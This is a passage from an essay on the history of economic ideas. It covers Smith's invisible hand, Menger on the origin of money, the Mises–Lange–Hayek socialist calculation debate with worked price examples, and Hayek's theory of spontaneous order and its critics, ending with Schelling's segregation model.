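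Smith leaves room for design here too. He thinks a statesman needs some general idea of good policy, and he praises Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, for giving people the best laws they could bear when he could not give them the best laws. In his view, a party leader who reforms a constitution with moderation becomes "the greatest and noblest of all characters". Ferguson gave lawgivers less credit and doubted that Romulus had founded much.

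Smith had even recommended the love of system in 1759. In the chapter about the landlord, he says that people who get roads mended seldom do it out of sympathy for the carriers. They enjoy seeing the machinery of government run smoothly, much as the man with the watch enjoys a fine mechanism. To awaken public spirit in a listener, he advises describing how the parts of a good government fit together, because a list of the benefits will make little impression. The man of system has the same taste, but he has no patience with people who obstruct his system.

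### What repetitive work does to the worker

Ferguson's worry about workmen who become parts of an engine reappears in the fifth book of the *Wealth of Nations*. In a passage reprinted in Teaching American History's *Education of Workers*, Smith says that ordinary work shapes most people's understanding. A man who spends his life on a few simple operations, he argues, never has to solve a problem, so he loses the habit of thinking and usually becomes about as "stupid and ignorant" as a person can be.

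Nobody intends this damage, which comes from the same division of labor that gives the public cheaper pins and coats. Employers divide the work because it pays, and a factory owner who gave his men more varied work would make fewer pins than his competitors. Smith therefore asks the government to step in.

Smith wanted the state to make sure that almost everyone learned to read, write and do accounts, with some elementary geometry and mechanics. He explains that the children of common people have little time for school, because their parents can scarcely afford to keep them and they must start work as soon as they are able. He knew that a modest system could succeed, and in a passage quoted by Adam Smith's Lost Legacy he says that Scotland's parish schools had taught almost all the common people to read, while England's charity schools had a similar effect on fewer children. He also made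 a political argument, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith on the Benefits of Public Education* (2017), that educated people are less prone to superstition and better at seeing through the complaints of factions.

Burgio thinks schooling is far too small a remedy for the harm done by repetitive work. Workers would get a few years of reading and geometry and then do that work for decades, so this criticism seems right unless schooling leaves them with interests they can pursue outside the factory. Drylie questions the usual view that Smith was choosing government over charity, because people in the eighteenth century regarded charity schools as one of their great successes and scholars have hardly tried to explain why Smith would abandon them. Whoever was to pay for the schooling, Smith did not want to leave workers' minds to the effects of the division of labour.

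### What Smith meant by the phrase

Apart from the 1759 and 1776 arguments, Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" in one other place, an essay on the history of astronomy. Wight, in *The Treatment of Smith's Invisible Hand*, notes that this use is about superstition in early systems of belief. Smith says that people in early societies attributed storms and other irregular events to the gods, but never thought "the invisible hand of Jupiter" necessary to make fire burn.

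Denis (2005), in *The Invisible Hand of God in Adam Smith*, takes the hand to be God's, and he has good evidence from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Just after the landlord passage, Smith writes that Providence did not forget the poor when it divided the earth among a few masters. Elsewhere Smith describes the universe as a machine that a benevolent God runs to produce as much happiness as possible, and says that a wise man should regard his own misfortunes as necessary to the whole. Smith added some of this in 1790, so Denis can rule out that he had outgrown it by the time he wrote the *Wealth of Nations*. Denis concludes that Smith wanted to reconcile his readers to the world, and that in Smith's view God guaranteed the good results of self-interest.

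This reading fits Smith's tone in 1759 better than it fits his argument in 1776. If God arranges everything for the best, He also arranged the import bans, and it is hard to see why Smith spent so many pages attacking them. But Denis finds contradictions in Smith's system that Smith never resolved, and this could be one of them. Whether the premises about stomachs, servants and capital are true does not depend on whether God exists. A believer might be more confident that other private actions will turn out as well, but he would not have shown how.

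Burgio, who thinks Smith's religious remarks can support either side, tries an indirect test. If Smith didn't see history as progress, he probably didn't believe Providence was guiding it. Burgio points out that Smith thought Europe's economic history had reversed the natural order, because foreign commerce developed first and then stimulated manufacturing and agriculture. The test is not decisive, since the God whom Denis describes could also achieve his ends indirectly.

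The historian Emma Rothschild suggested in 2001, as Burgio reports, that the phrase may have been an ironic joke. Smith's essay on astronomy gives this some support, because there he used an invisible hand as an example of what credulous people believe in. He might well have been amused to apply the phrase to landlords and merchants. But even if the phrase was a joke, he set out the merchant's reasons too carefully for the arguments to be jokes as well. Wight also reports a much narrower reading, which he attributes to the economists Joseph Persky and William Grampp. They infer that the merchant who keeps his capital at home also strengthens his country's defence.

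Jacob Viner, who took Mandeville's "skilful politician" literally, also denied that Smith was a doctrinaire advocate of laissez-faire, the policy of leaving trade alone. Conversable Economist (2026) reprints part of his essay, written in 1927 for the 150th anniversary of the *Wealth of Nations*. Smith made exceptions throughout the book. He accepted a legal limit on interest rates, wanted to forbid banks to issue small notes, and approved of a law that made some employers pay wages in money instead of goods. In the chapter that contains the invisible hand, he defended the Navigation Acts, which reserved much of Britain's trade for British ships. He thought they made the country poorer, but he valued defence above wealth. Viner concluded that Smith had limited trust in both self-interest and government, and judged each case by its circumstances.

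Twentieth-century economists attached the phrase "invisible hand" to a more exact claim. In the early 1950s, Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved what textbooks call the first theorem of welfare economics. Competitive markets are in equilibrium when prices are such that buyers want exactly what sellers offer. The theorem states that this outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

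The proof is short. Suppose another arrangement would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person did not buy the better bundle of goods, so he could not afford it. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least as much as the old one, or they could have bought it and had money left over for something more. Adding these costs together gives

$$\sum_i p\cdot x_i' \;>\; \sum_i p\cdot \omega_i + \sum_j p\cdot y_j \;\ge\; \sum_i p\cdot \omega_i + \sum_j p\cdot y_j'$$

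Here *p* stands for the market prices, *x*ᵢ′ is what person *i* would consume under the new arrangement, and *ω*ᵢ is what that person owned at the start. Firm *j* produces *y*ⱼ, after subtracting what it uses up, and would produce *y*ⱼ′ under the new arrangement. The middle expression is everyone's total income, which is the value of what they owned at the start plus the firms' profits. The last step holds because firms already chose their most profitable output. Under the new arrangement, people would therefore consume goods worth more than everything available to them, which is impossible.

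Each step depends on a condition. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given, which the mill owner without rivals does not. Everything people care about must have a price, including clean air and goods to be delivered in the future. People must know what they are buying, and they must always want a little more of something. No real economy meets all of these conditions, and Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, a government could in general improve on the result. Smith was not optimistic that an actual government would do so.

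The theorem is more rigorous than Smith's argument but covers less of what he described. It leaves out the merchant's wish to keep his goods where he can see them, and it begins after prices have settled, whereas Smith's merchants are still looking for the best use of their capital. It also doesn't cover the landlord's grain. If the landlord kept all 1,000 sacks for his own purposes and the other 98 households starved, the outcome could still be Pareto efficient, because feeding them would mean taking grain that he wanted to keep.

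## Hayek on prices and dispersed knowledge, 1871 to 1945

Smith describes merchants looking for the best use of their capital, but he says little about how they learn that a need on the other side of the world has become more urgent. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a buyer usually needs to know only the price. He developed this argument in a dispute over whether a socialist state could plan an economy, and he built on an earlier Viennese account of how money arose without a plan.

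### Money without a lawgiver

Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school of economics, first explained the origin of money in an 1871 book. The later English version, Menger's *On the Origins of Money* (1892), tries to explain why people hand over useful goods for little metal disks that they can neither eat nor wear. Plato, Aristotle and the Roman jurists supposed that a law or a general agreement had turned the disks into money. Menger objected that such an event would have had to happen in many places and that people would have remembered it, yet no reliable record describes one.

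Menger starts from barter. A wants something that B has, B wants something that C has, and C wants something that A has. All three could be satisfied, but no two of them can trade. The solution depends on what Menger calls saleableness, which is how easily an owner can sell a thing at any time for close to its going price. Someone who has to sell corn in an organised market loses a few pence at most, while someone who has to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts loses far more.

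Suppose a man has a telescope and wants shoes. One trader in 100 wants a telescope, and one in 50 has shoes to spare. If the two are unrelated, about one trader in 5,000 fits both. But half the traders have spare salt, and half would like some. He can expect to swap the telescope for salt after about 200 meetings, and the salt for shoes after another 100. He is better off taking salt he doesn't need, even if nobody else has thought of accepting salt in order to trade it for something else.

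This makes Menger's first step easier than the one in Hume's account of convention, where each rower needs the other to row. Menger thought a few shrewd traders made the discovery and others copied them after seeing them prosper. As more people accept salt in order to pass it on, it becomes easier to sell. If every trader had salt and would accept it, the man with the telescope would need only about 150 meetings. Gold and silver eventually displaced goods like salt because people wanted them nearly everywhere and they are durable, easy to divide and cheap to transport for their value. Menger called money the "unpremeditated resultant" of all these efforts. States later improved it by minting coins of reliable weight. He accepted that a legislature could also create money from nothing, though he didn't think money had usually begun that way.

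Menger showed that money could arise without a plan, but not that it did. The lack of records of a plan is weak evidence, because the societies where money arose kept few records of anything. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey wrote in 1985 that nobody had ever described a pure barter economy, let alone money emerging from one. The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp had argued in 1905 that the state creates money, giving a token value by accepting it for taxes. Central banks now manage money deliberately, so even if Menger was right about its origin, modern money is partly designed, though most prices quoted in it are not.

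### Why Mises thought planners could not calculate

During the First World War, governments directed much of European industry, and the Viennese social scientist Otto Neurath proposed that a socialist economy could go further and do without money. Menger's follower Ludwig von Mises replied with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), which began the socialist calculation debate. Hoff (1949), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Society*, cites the Italian economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone among those who had raised the problem of socialist calculation earlier, but Mises stated it in a form that socialists felt they had to answer.

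Mises imagines a state that owns all the means of production and gives everyone coupons for consumer goods. A teetotaller will swap his beer for something else, and smokers may settle on five cigarettes for a cigar. People could still use money for such trades, and the planners could learn from the trades what people want. But nobody would buy or sell machines, land or raw materials, because the state would own them all, so they would have no prices.

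Mises thinks the planners could easily decide that they prefer 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, but they could not find the cheapest way to produce the wine. His example is a new railway, which is easier to follow with some made-up figures. A short route through a tunnel takes 5,000 tonnes of steel and 200,000 hours of labour. A longer route around the hill takes 8,000 tonnes of steel but only 140,000 hours. If a tonne of steel costs as much as 10 hours of labour, the long route is cheaper, at the equivalent of 220,000 hours against 250,000. If a tonne costs as much as 30 hours, the tunnel is cheaper, at 350,000 against 380,000. An engineer can't work out which price is right by studying steel, because it depends on what else people could do with the steel and the labour.

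Some socialists proposed to measure value in hours of labour. Mises replies with an example of two products that each take 10 hours. One uses 8 hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to extract, and the other uses 9 hours and one unit. Counted in labour they are equal, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. He adds that an hour of skilled work is not worth the same as an hour of simple work, and that only a market in what people produce can establish the ratio.

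Mises concedes that state-owned firms in a market economy can calculate, because they buy and sell at prices formed by other people's trade. He also concedes that planners could keep using the arrangement they inherited from the market if nothing ever changed. But real conditions always change, and planners would then be "groping in the dark". Mises concludes that socialism is "the abolition of rational economy".

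The weakest step is his claim that a socialist state could not create real prices. He considers letting a state coal syndicate charge a state iron syndicate for coal, and says that no price can form unless both own what they trade. His best reason, given later in the essay, is that managers who neither gain nor lose their own money will not run a business as carefully as an owner would. That argument is about motives and does not prove that a state could not set a price for coal.

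### Lange's board and its price list

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought a state could find the right prices by trial and error. *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936) keeps free markets for consumer goods and has a Central Planning Board set the prices of machines and materials. The board tells managers to choose the cheapest method at those prices and to keep producing until marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. It raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up.

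One can write the rule as

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + k\,(D_t - S_t)$$

where *p* is the price of steel in one round, *D* is the amount managers ask for, *S* is the amount they supply, and *k* is how strongly the board reacts to the gap. Suppose managers want 1,000 − 5*p* tonnes and supply 200 + 3*p*. The two match at a price of 100, but the board doesn't know that and starts at 80. Managers ask for 600 tonnes and supply 440. With *k* at 0.1, the board raises the price to 96, then to 99.2 and then to 99.8. With *k* at 0.3, it jumps to 128 and then falls to about 61, and each correction overshoots by more than the last. The method works only if the board reacts with about the right strength, but the board never has to learn why anybody wants steel.

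Lange thanked Mises for making socialists take the problem seriously and proposed a statue of him in the hall of the Central Planning Board. According to the economist Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Lange also argued that his system would improve on a market in two ways. Incomes would be more equal, because nobody would receive income from capital, and planners would direct long-term investment better than investors' shifting opinions do.

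Kochanowicz also summarises Hayek's 1940 reply. Hayek argued that the board would need many inspectors to check the managers' figures, and that the inspectors would have to know how the managers could have produced more cheaply. If a manager reports that a pump costs 90 to make when a better method would cost 70, his books will look correct. In a market, a rival who knows the better method can sell the pump for 80 and take his customers. Hayek also pointed out that firms order much of their equipment to their own specifications. A board can adjust the price of standard steel when it sees a surplus or shortage, but it will see neither for a ship that only one company wants.

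Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* says Lange changed his mind repeatedly about whether socialism was feasible, and in the 1960s he returned to the question to consider the use of computers. No country adopted his scheme in full. The Soviet government issued commands, and its officials set millions of prices that seldom responded to shortages in the way he wanted. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, write that the collapse of communism discredited central planning for more than a generation. The collapse is better evidence against planning by command than against Lange's scheme, and even for command planning, the effects of missing markets are hard to separate from those of dictatorship.

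### What the planner does not know

Lange had conceded that planners need prices, so Hayek could no longer answer him by repeating Mises's argument. He asked instead where the knowledge behind the prices comes from. In a 1936 address, *Economics and Knowledge*, he had already complained that equilibrium theory consists of tautologies and applies to the real world only if economists add an account of how people learn. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, applied this argument to planning.

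Hayek first supposes that a central planner, a single body that decides how to use resources across a whole economy, knows all the resources, all the techniques and everybody's preferences. The best plan would then follow by logic. But Hayek denies that anyone could ever be in this position, because the relevant knowledge is dispersed. It exists only as incomplete and sometimes contradictory pieces that separate people hold.

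Hayek accepts that a committee of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. He is interested in another kind, knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine is standing idle, another that a colleague has a skill nobody is using. A shipper makes his living filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, and almost all an estate agent's knowledge is of which opportunities are open this week. Hayek thinks people look down on such knowledge because those who profit from it seem to have discovered nothing. He considers filling an empty ship as useful as finding a better technique.

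Hayek argues that reports to a planner would not be enough, because statistics have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be just what matters. A table might list 100 lorries in a district when ten have broken axles and five are on the wrong side of a flooded river. His claim that this knowledge "by its nature" cannot enter statistics goes too far, since somebody could report the axles. His argument about speed is stronger, because the facts change daily and people often notice a useful one only when they have a decision to make. Some of what they know is know-how that they can't fully put into words, a point that became important later in the debate.

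Hayek thought economic problems arise only when something changes, so the amount of change matters. Mises's imaginary world without change would need no new decisions. Hayek thought planners underestimated how much managers must adjust even after building a factory. The roof needs tiles, the office needs stationery, and when one supplier fails to deliver, another has to step in at once. He argued that this constant adjustment keeps production steady, and that economists who look only at national totals miss it.

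Hayek concludes that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who knows the circumstances and can act on them immediately. But this man sees only his own surroundings, and almost anything that happens elsewhere could affect what he ought to do. Hayek answers that the man needs to know how much harder or easier it has become to get the things he uses, compared with other things, and how much more or less urgently people want what he makes. He doesn't need to know about the events that caused these changes.

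He can learn this from the price system, the set of market prices through which buyers and sellers adjust to one another. Hayek compares him to an engineer who watches a few dials. Hayek argues that even one person who ran a small, self-contained economy and knew everything about it would need something similar. That person would give each scarce material a number showing how much depended on it, to avoid rethinking the whole plan after every small change.

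### A tonne of tin

In Hayek's example, a new use for tin has appeared somewhere in the world, or a source of supply has disappeared. He gives no figures, but suppose tin costs 100 a tonne and three manufacturers each buy one tonne. The first makes biscuit tins and would pay up to 105, because above that price cardboard boxes would serve him better. The second cans fish and would pay up to 115. The third makes solder, has no good substitute, and would pay up to 150.

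The price rises to 120. The biscuit-tin maker and the canner stop buying, which frees two tonnes that were worth 105 and 115 to them, and those tonnes go to buyers who will pay at least 120 a tonne. The solder maker keeps buying and pays the extra 20. None of the three knows why the price rose, and each looks only at the price and his own business.

An official with one tonne left to share out would have to know who needed it most. If he chose by lot, the tonne would be worth about 123 on average to whoever got it, instead of 150. If he asked the three manufacturers, each would have a reason to exaggerate. With a market price, they reveal enough about what the tonne is worth to them by buying or not buying, and the solder maker doesn't have to explain why it needs the tonne.

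The effects spread beyond tin because the biscuit-tin maker now buys cardboard, which raises its price slightly and leads other people to use a little less of it. The price of tin reached 120 because a few traders who knew about the lost mine or the new demand began to bid more or sell less. Everybody else could respond to the price without knowing the cause. Hayek called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people could come to use a material more sparingly without being ordered to. He said he chose the word to shock readers who took this for granted.

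The price alone is enough for a manufacturer deciding whether to buy a tonne of tin this month. It is less adequate if he is considering a cardboard-folding machine that will last ten years. He would then like to know whether the price will stay at 120, which depends partly on whether a mine has flooded for a few weeks or run out. He can look at tin prices for later delivery, but few such contracts run for ten years. This gives some support to Lange's doubts about long-term investment, although Lange's board would also have had to guess the future.

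Hayek claims less for the price system than his tone suggests. Like Ferguson, who wrote that nations stumble upon establishments, he says that people stumbled upon prices without understanding them and have not yet learned to make the best use of them. He says that nobody has yet designed another system that leaves people as free to choose their occupations and use their own knowledge, not that the most suitable system appeared by a miracle. He also quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilization advances as we learn to do more things without thinking about them. Ferguson had noticed the same thing in workshops and feared its effect on the workmen.

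### When the price is wrong

A price can leave out externalities, which are costs that fall on people who neither buy nor sell the good. Suppose smelting a tonne of tin does 40 worth of damage to crops nearby. The full cost of a tonne is then 160 rather than 120, so even the solder maker, who values it at 150, should stop buying, though he has responded correctly to a price that was too low.

Mises discussed a similar case in 1920, that of a man working out whether a waterworks will be profitable. His calculation cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it will spoil, except through lost tourist trade. Mises saw little difficulty here, because people value beauty directly and can weigh it against money without a calculation. That is reasonable if the builder is also the person who enjoys the waterfall. But the farmers near the smelter have no part in the decision, even though they know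 how much they value their crops.

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that prices do not work properly for factory smoke or deforestation and that the state may need to regulate these harms, but he denied that this was a reason to replace prices where they do work. A government could also correct the price with a tax of 40 a tonne, a remedy economists associate with Arthur Pigou. A Hayekian can reply that officials would have to know the size of the damage, which the farmers know better. This is a real difficulty, though a tax of 35 would still bring the price much closer to the correct level than no tax.

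Prices can also mislead about scarcity. In a footnote to his article on money, Menger distinguishes "uneconomic" prices that come from error or caprice from those that arise because sellers withhold part of the supply. Tin was an example of the second kind. From 1931, the governments of the main producing countries restricted its export by agreement for much of the decade to raise the price. Hayek says it does not matter to users whether tin has become more expensive because of new demand or lost supply. But if a cartel is holding tin back, the biscuit-tin maker switches to cardboard even though producers could have sold him tin for less than 105.

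Hayek would not have defended the cartel. He describes monopoly as a halfway house between central planning and competition, in which organised industries do the planning, and says few people like it when they see it. Excluding cartels makes his argument depend on competition, as Smith's argument about the merchant did.

Misleading prices are harder for Hayek to deal with. If speculators buy tin only because they expect other people to pay more next month, the price may reach 120 with no change in mines or needs. The biscuit-tin maker and the canner will then stop using tin that sits in warehouses. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes had compared professional investors to competitors in a newspaper contest who pick the faces they think others will pick. Hayek concedes in the essay that adjustments are probably never perfect, but he objects to judging them against a model in which everyone already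 knows nearly everything. He asks only that people "move in the right direction". This is a fair standard for most shortages, but during a speculative rise people may move in the wrong direction, and Hayek has to rely on losses eventually driving the speculators out.

In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found a more basic limit on what prices can convey. If anyone could learn everything worth knowing from the price, nobody would spend money finding out about mines, and the price would then have no information to reflect. Prices must therefore leave out some of what the best-informed traders know, so that these traders can earn a return on what they spend on information. This is consistent with Hayek's examples of the shipper and the estate agent, who earn their living from knowledge that others don't yet have.

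### Whose limits

The explanation of how tin moves requires only that each of the three manufacturers stop buying when the price passes his limit. A device that compared two numbers could do that. Hayek explains how buyers with different limits, here 105, 115 and 150, coordinate their actions, but he takes for granted that people set those limits and have the money to pay them.

The biscuit-tin maker will pay at most 105 for tin because he knows from working with biscuits that cardboard would do nearly as well. His customers' aims matter too. He will pay for tin only because households buy biscuits, and the solder maker will pay 150 only because somebody wants the radios his customers assemble. Hayek defines the economic problem as making the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Mises had described the consumer's part more explicitly, writing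 that everybody helps to form prices twice, as a consumer who ranks finished goods and as a producer who puts materials to their most rewarding use.

Near the end of the essay, Hayek criticises Joseph Schumpeter, another economist trained in Vienna, for treating economic life as quantities of goods that act on one another "almost, it would seem, without any intervention of human minds". Schumpeter had argued that when consumers value finished goods, they automatically value the machines and materials that go into them. Hayek answers that this would follow only for someone who also knew the supply of every material, and no one does. He wanted economists to explain how people with partial knowledge learn from one another, and in 1945 he had no reason to ask whether anything other than a person might do the learning.

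The money behind the limits receives even less attention. A limit is the most that a buyer can and will pay, so it depends on his customers' incomes as well as their wants. If the households that buy the biscuits are poor, a rise in their wages might allow the manufacturer to pay 125 for tin, and he would keep buying at 120 even though nothing about biscuits or cardboard had changed. Hayek's claim that tin users move in the right direction is true for a given distribution of income, and a different one would have sent the tin elsewhere. Lange had at least considered income, since he counted greater equality as an advantage of his scheme.

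Most people get their money by selling their work, as Smith's day-labourer with the woollen coat did. A household that loses its wages may want biscuits as much as before and know just as much about them, but it can no longer pay for them, so its wants no longer affect what the biscuit-tin maker will pay for tin.

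## Hayek's general theory of spontaneous order and its critics, 1951 to 1988

Hayek argued in 1945 that manufacturers who looked only at the price of tin could respond to events they knew nothing about. This required people to keep contracts and respect one another's property, rules that Hayek took for granted at the time but spent much of the next four decades studying. He came to believe that general rules, like prices, let people use knowledge that no ruler has, and that groups with better rules outgrow and replace other groups. Critics have damaged his claim about groups much more than his claim about knowledge.

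### Polanyi's puzzle

Michael Polanyi was a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy and opposed proposals to plan scientific research. According to Dale's *'Our world was made by nature'* (2018), Polanyi distinguished spontaneous from corporate orders in a 1948 essay and returned to the subject in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). In a corporate order, such as a ship's crew or an army, an executive pursues one overriding goal and passes instructions down. In a spontaneous order, each person decides for himself and adjusts to what the others have done.

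Polanyi later illustrated this with a jigsaw puzzle that several people have to finish quickly. If each takes a share of the pieces home, hardly any will fit together. If one person directs every move, the group can work only as fast as that person can think. They do best at one table, where each watches for gaps they can fill as the others add pieces. Polanyi thought scientists work like this when they read one another's results. The comparison suits science, where nature fixes the answer, better than society, which has no finished picture to match.

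Hayek cites *The Logic of Liberty* in *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), where he calls an order "polycentric" if it results from its members' separate responses to their own circumstances.

### Made orders and grown orders

In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), Hayek defines an order as a state of affairs in which someone who knows one part can form expectations about the rest that will probably prove correct. He uses two Greek words to distinguish a made order (*taxis*), such as an order of battle, from a grown one (*cosmos*). Someone who makes an order does so for a purpose and can make it only as complex as he can survey. A cosmos can be far more complex than any mind could grasp, and it has no purpose of its own, although people may find it useful for many of theirs.

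Hayek compared a cosmos to iron filings that arrange themselves above a magnet. As in his crystal example, we can predict the general shape but not the details.

In a society, the rules that people follow take the place of the magnet. People can follow these rules without being able to state them, as most speakers do with grammar. Not all rules produce a social order. If everyone tried to kill whomever he met, or fled at the sight of other people, behaviour would be perfectly regular but there would be no society.

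Hayek's view of law grew out of this. A pamphlet from the Institute of Economic Affairs (1968) summarises his distinction between *nomos*, a rule of just conduct that applies to everybody, and *thesis*, one that applies to particular people or serves the rulers' ends. "Drive on the left" is a nomos, because it leaves drivers to decide where to go. A haulage firm's rule that its drivers must report to the depot at six is a thesis. Drivers who obey only the general rule can use what they know about the roads and their own business, much as the biscuit-tin maker used what he knew about cardboard.

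Hayek argued in 1964 that an organisation can sensibly fix its structure by command and leave the details to rules, but that nobody can improve a spontaneous order by commanding its members, because only they know the circumstances that make them act as they do. The second claim is too strong. When the lights fail at a busy junction, a police officer who commands drivers to go one at a time improves a spontaneous flow of traffic, because he can see what each driver cannot.

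Critics also doubt that spontaneous and designed order are as separate as Hayek made them. Dale reports Timothy Sandefur's argument that one observer may see an evolved rule being applied where another sees a planner intervening. Dale's own example is East Germany's politburo, which issued decrees for a whole country while under pressure from consumers, workers and foreign powers. The distinction is easier to defend if one says which pattern one means, as with Smith's pin factory and woollen coat.

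### The 1967 essay

Hayek's *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* takes its title from a remark by Ferguson, which Hayek used to sum up his theory of spontaneous order. According to Contemporary Thinkers, it first appeared in French, in a Paris volume honouring the economist Jacques Rueff. A Spanish journal reprinted it as *Los resultados de la acción del hombre* (2016).

Hayek argued that people had drawn the old division between natural and artificial in two different places. Some call a thing artificial if it depends on human action, and others only if somebody planned it. The English language is artificial by the first test and natural by the second, and writers who did not notice the difference could move wrongly from "people made this" to "somebody designed this". Hayek found a better usage in Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, who called a price natural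 when it arose without any decree, although it depended on what people wanted. He blamed the followers of Descartes for losing this sense of the word. He called their mistake constructivism, the belief that useful institutions come from deliberate design and can therefore be redesigned at will.

Hayek thought this mistake still governed the philosophy of law. He took legal positivists to hold that the law is whatever a legislator has willed, so that "unjust law" becomes a contradiction in terms. He answered that law is much older than legislation, and that no written code is complete enough for judges to apply without unwritten ideas of justice. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks of law as a sovereign's orders, but it does not apply to H. L. A. Hart, the leading English positivist of the time. Hart had argued in 1961 that a legal system rests on the customary practice of its officials,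 and he thought positivism made it easier to call a valid law unjust.

### A market has no ranking of aims

Hayek also objected to calling a market an economy. Gray (1982) explains in *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* that an economy, in the strict sense, is something like a household, an army or a company, whose members serve a limited set of aims in an agreed order of importance. A market connects many such economies without any agreement about aims. A paper merchant can supply both a church and an atheist society, and neither has to approve of the other. Hayek called this larger order a *catallaxy*, from a Greek verb meaning "to exchange" that could also mean turning an enemy into a friend.

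A company's directors can ask whether they are spending its money on the right things, because the company has a budget and a list of priorities. Hayek thought it a mistake to ask this of a catallaxy, which has neither. He objected to the phrase "society distributes income", since nobody hands out the shares, and concluded that the usual idea of social justice is meaningless.

This does not follow. Suppose the law gives the whole of an estate to the eldest son. Nobody decided that a particular younger son should be poor, but the legislators know what the rule does to younger sons and could change it. They can be responsible for keeping the rule without having chosen each result. Hayek can hardly deny this, because he describes legal rules as the main means by which people can influence a spontaneous order.

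### Rules that support more people

Hayek had to explain why the rules of property and contract would be good if nobody designed them. He answered with a theory of cultural evolution, which he stated most fully in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988).

Hayek thought that people's instincts were formed in small roving bands, whose members shared their aims and their food, and that these instincts are of little help in dealing with strangers. In his account, some groups happened to adopt rules that went against their instincts, such as respecting the property of outsiders and keeping bargains with people they would never meet again. Their members disliked the rules and did not understand what they were for. But these groups could trade more widely and feed more people, so they had more children, took in outsiders and displaced their neighbours. Hayek wrote that we did not select the rules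 but that "these constraints selected us". This kind of evolution is much faster than genetic evolution because people pass on the rules by teaching and imitation, and can learn them from anyone.

Gray summarises the mechanism as imitation of rules that bring success, which ultimately means "the growth of human numbers". In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek used population mainly to warn against socialism. Billions of people are alive who could not live by hunting or village farming, and he claimed that following socialist morality "would destroy much of present humankind".

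Hayek also argued that population growth need not make anyone poorer, even if average income falls. Suppose 100 people earn 10 each. A new factory raises their incomes to 11 and provides work at 4 for 50 others who would otherwise have died young or never been born. The average falls from 10 to about 8.7, although nobody has lost anything. Hayek concluded that capitalism created the proletariat in the sense that it allowed more poor people to be born and survive, and he called it absurd to say that the rich had taken what belonged to the poor.

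The conclusion depends on what the 50 people had before. If they had earned 6 each on small plots until a landowner fenced off the fields, they would have lost 2 each while the other 100 gained 1 each, and the average would have stayed at about 8.7. The final figures are the same in both stories, so we cannot tell from them which one is true of a real country.

Even Hayek's admirers were uneasy about measuring success by population. *Hayek and the Forces of History*, a review published by Libertarianism.org, accepts that many people now alive depend on the market's rules. It credits Hayek with leaving out of the book a claim that had worried readers of earlier drafts, that population size as such is the criterion of evolutionary success. A country's population can double while everyone in it eats worse. Hayek himself observed that wealthy groups stop growing and that populations grow fastest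 on the edges of market economies. So once a country is rich, its rules have to spread mainly because others copy them.

### What an invisible hand explanation has to show

While Hayek was working on this theory, philosophers began to ask what such an explanation must contain. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defined an invisible hand explanation as one that shows how something that looks designed came about without anyone intending it. He distinguished equilibrium processes, in which people's adjustments to one another produce a pattern, from filter processes, in which something removes whatever does not fit the pattern.

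One of Nozick's examples of an invisible hand explanation is how an adviser can gain a reputation for wisdom by luck. If 1,024 people each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no policy questions, on average one of them will get all ten right. Selection arguments face the same difficulty, because a handful of societies have survived thousands of years of war and plague, and some of their rules may have had nothing to do with their survival.

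Nozick used the method to explain the state. People without a government might hire firms to protect them, the strongest firm in each region would attract most of the customers, and it would come to do what a minimal state does. He thought we learn something from seeing how a state could have arisen this way, even if no state did.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit set stricter conditions in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1978). Each stage should consist of things people would ordinarily do, since an explanation that needs a string of coincidences explains little. She also separated how a practice arose from why it persists. Menger's account of traders may explain how people began to use silver as money, but they may have kept using it because kings demanded taxes in it. Evidence for one explanation would not support the other.

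Hayek took nearly the opposite view. In the 1967 essay he credited Menger with showing that how an institution arose and how it works are essentially one problem, because institutions took the form they did by coordinating people better than the alternatives they displaced. As with the footpath, this holds only if there were alternatives and the better one prevailed. Menger was more careful about praising institutions and, as Barry points out, did not think an unplanned origin was a reason to approve of one.

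### A street that nobody wanted to divide

One of Nozick's examples is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed around 1970 how neighbourhoods can become segregated even though hardly anyone wants them to be. The following figures illustrate one version of the model.

Ten green and ten blue families live on a street. The least tolerant green family will stay as long as half the street is green. The next will stay as long as 45% is green, the next 40%, and so on down to a family that is content with 5%. Everybody is satisfied. Then the most tolerant green family moves away for a job, and a blue family buys the house. The street is now 45% green, so the family that wanted half leaves. Another blue family moves in, the green share drops to 40%, and the family that wanted 45% leaves. This continues until no green family is left. If the *least* tolerant family had moved away instead,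 nobody else would have left.

In another version, Schelling put two kinds of coin on a chequerboard and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The coins usually ended up in large separate blocks, even when the rule let a coin stay where its own kind was in the minority.

Hayek had always said that some rules produce disorder, but the families on this street follow the rules he recommended. Each owns its house, sells it freely and keeps its contracts. The explanation has the same form as Menger's account of money, and none of the families sought the result.

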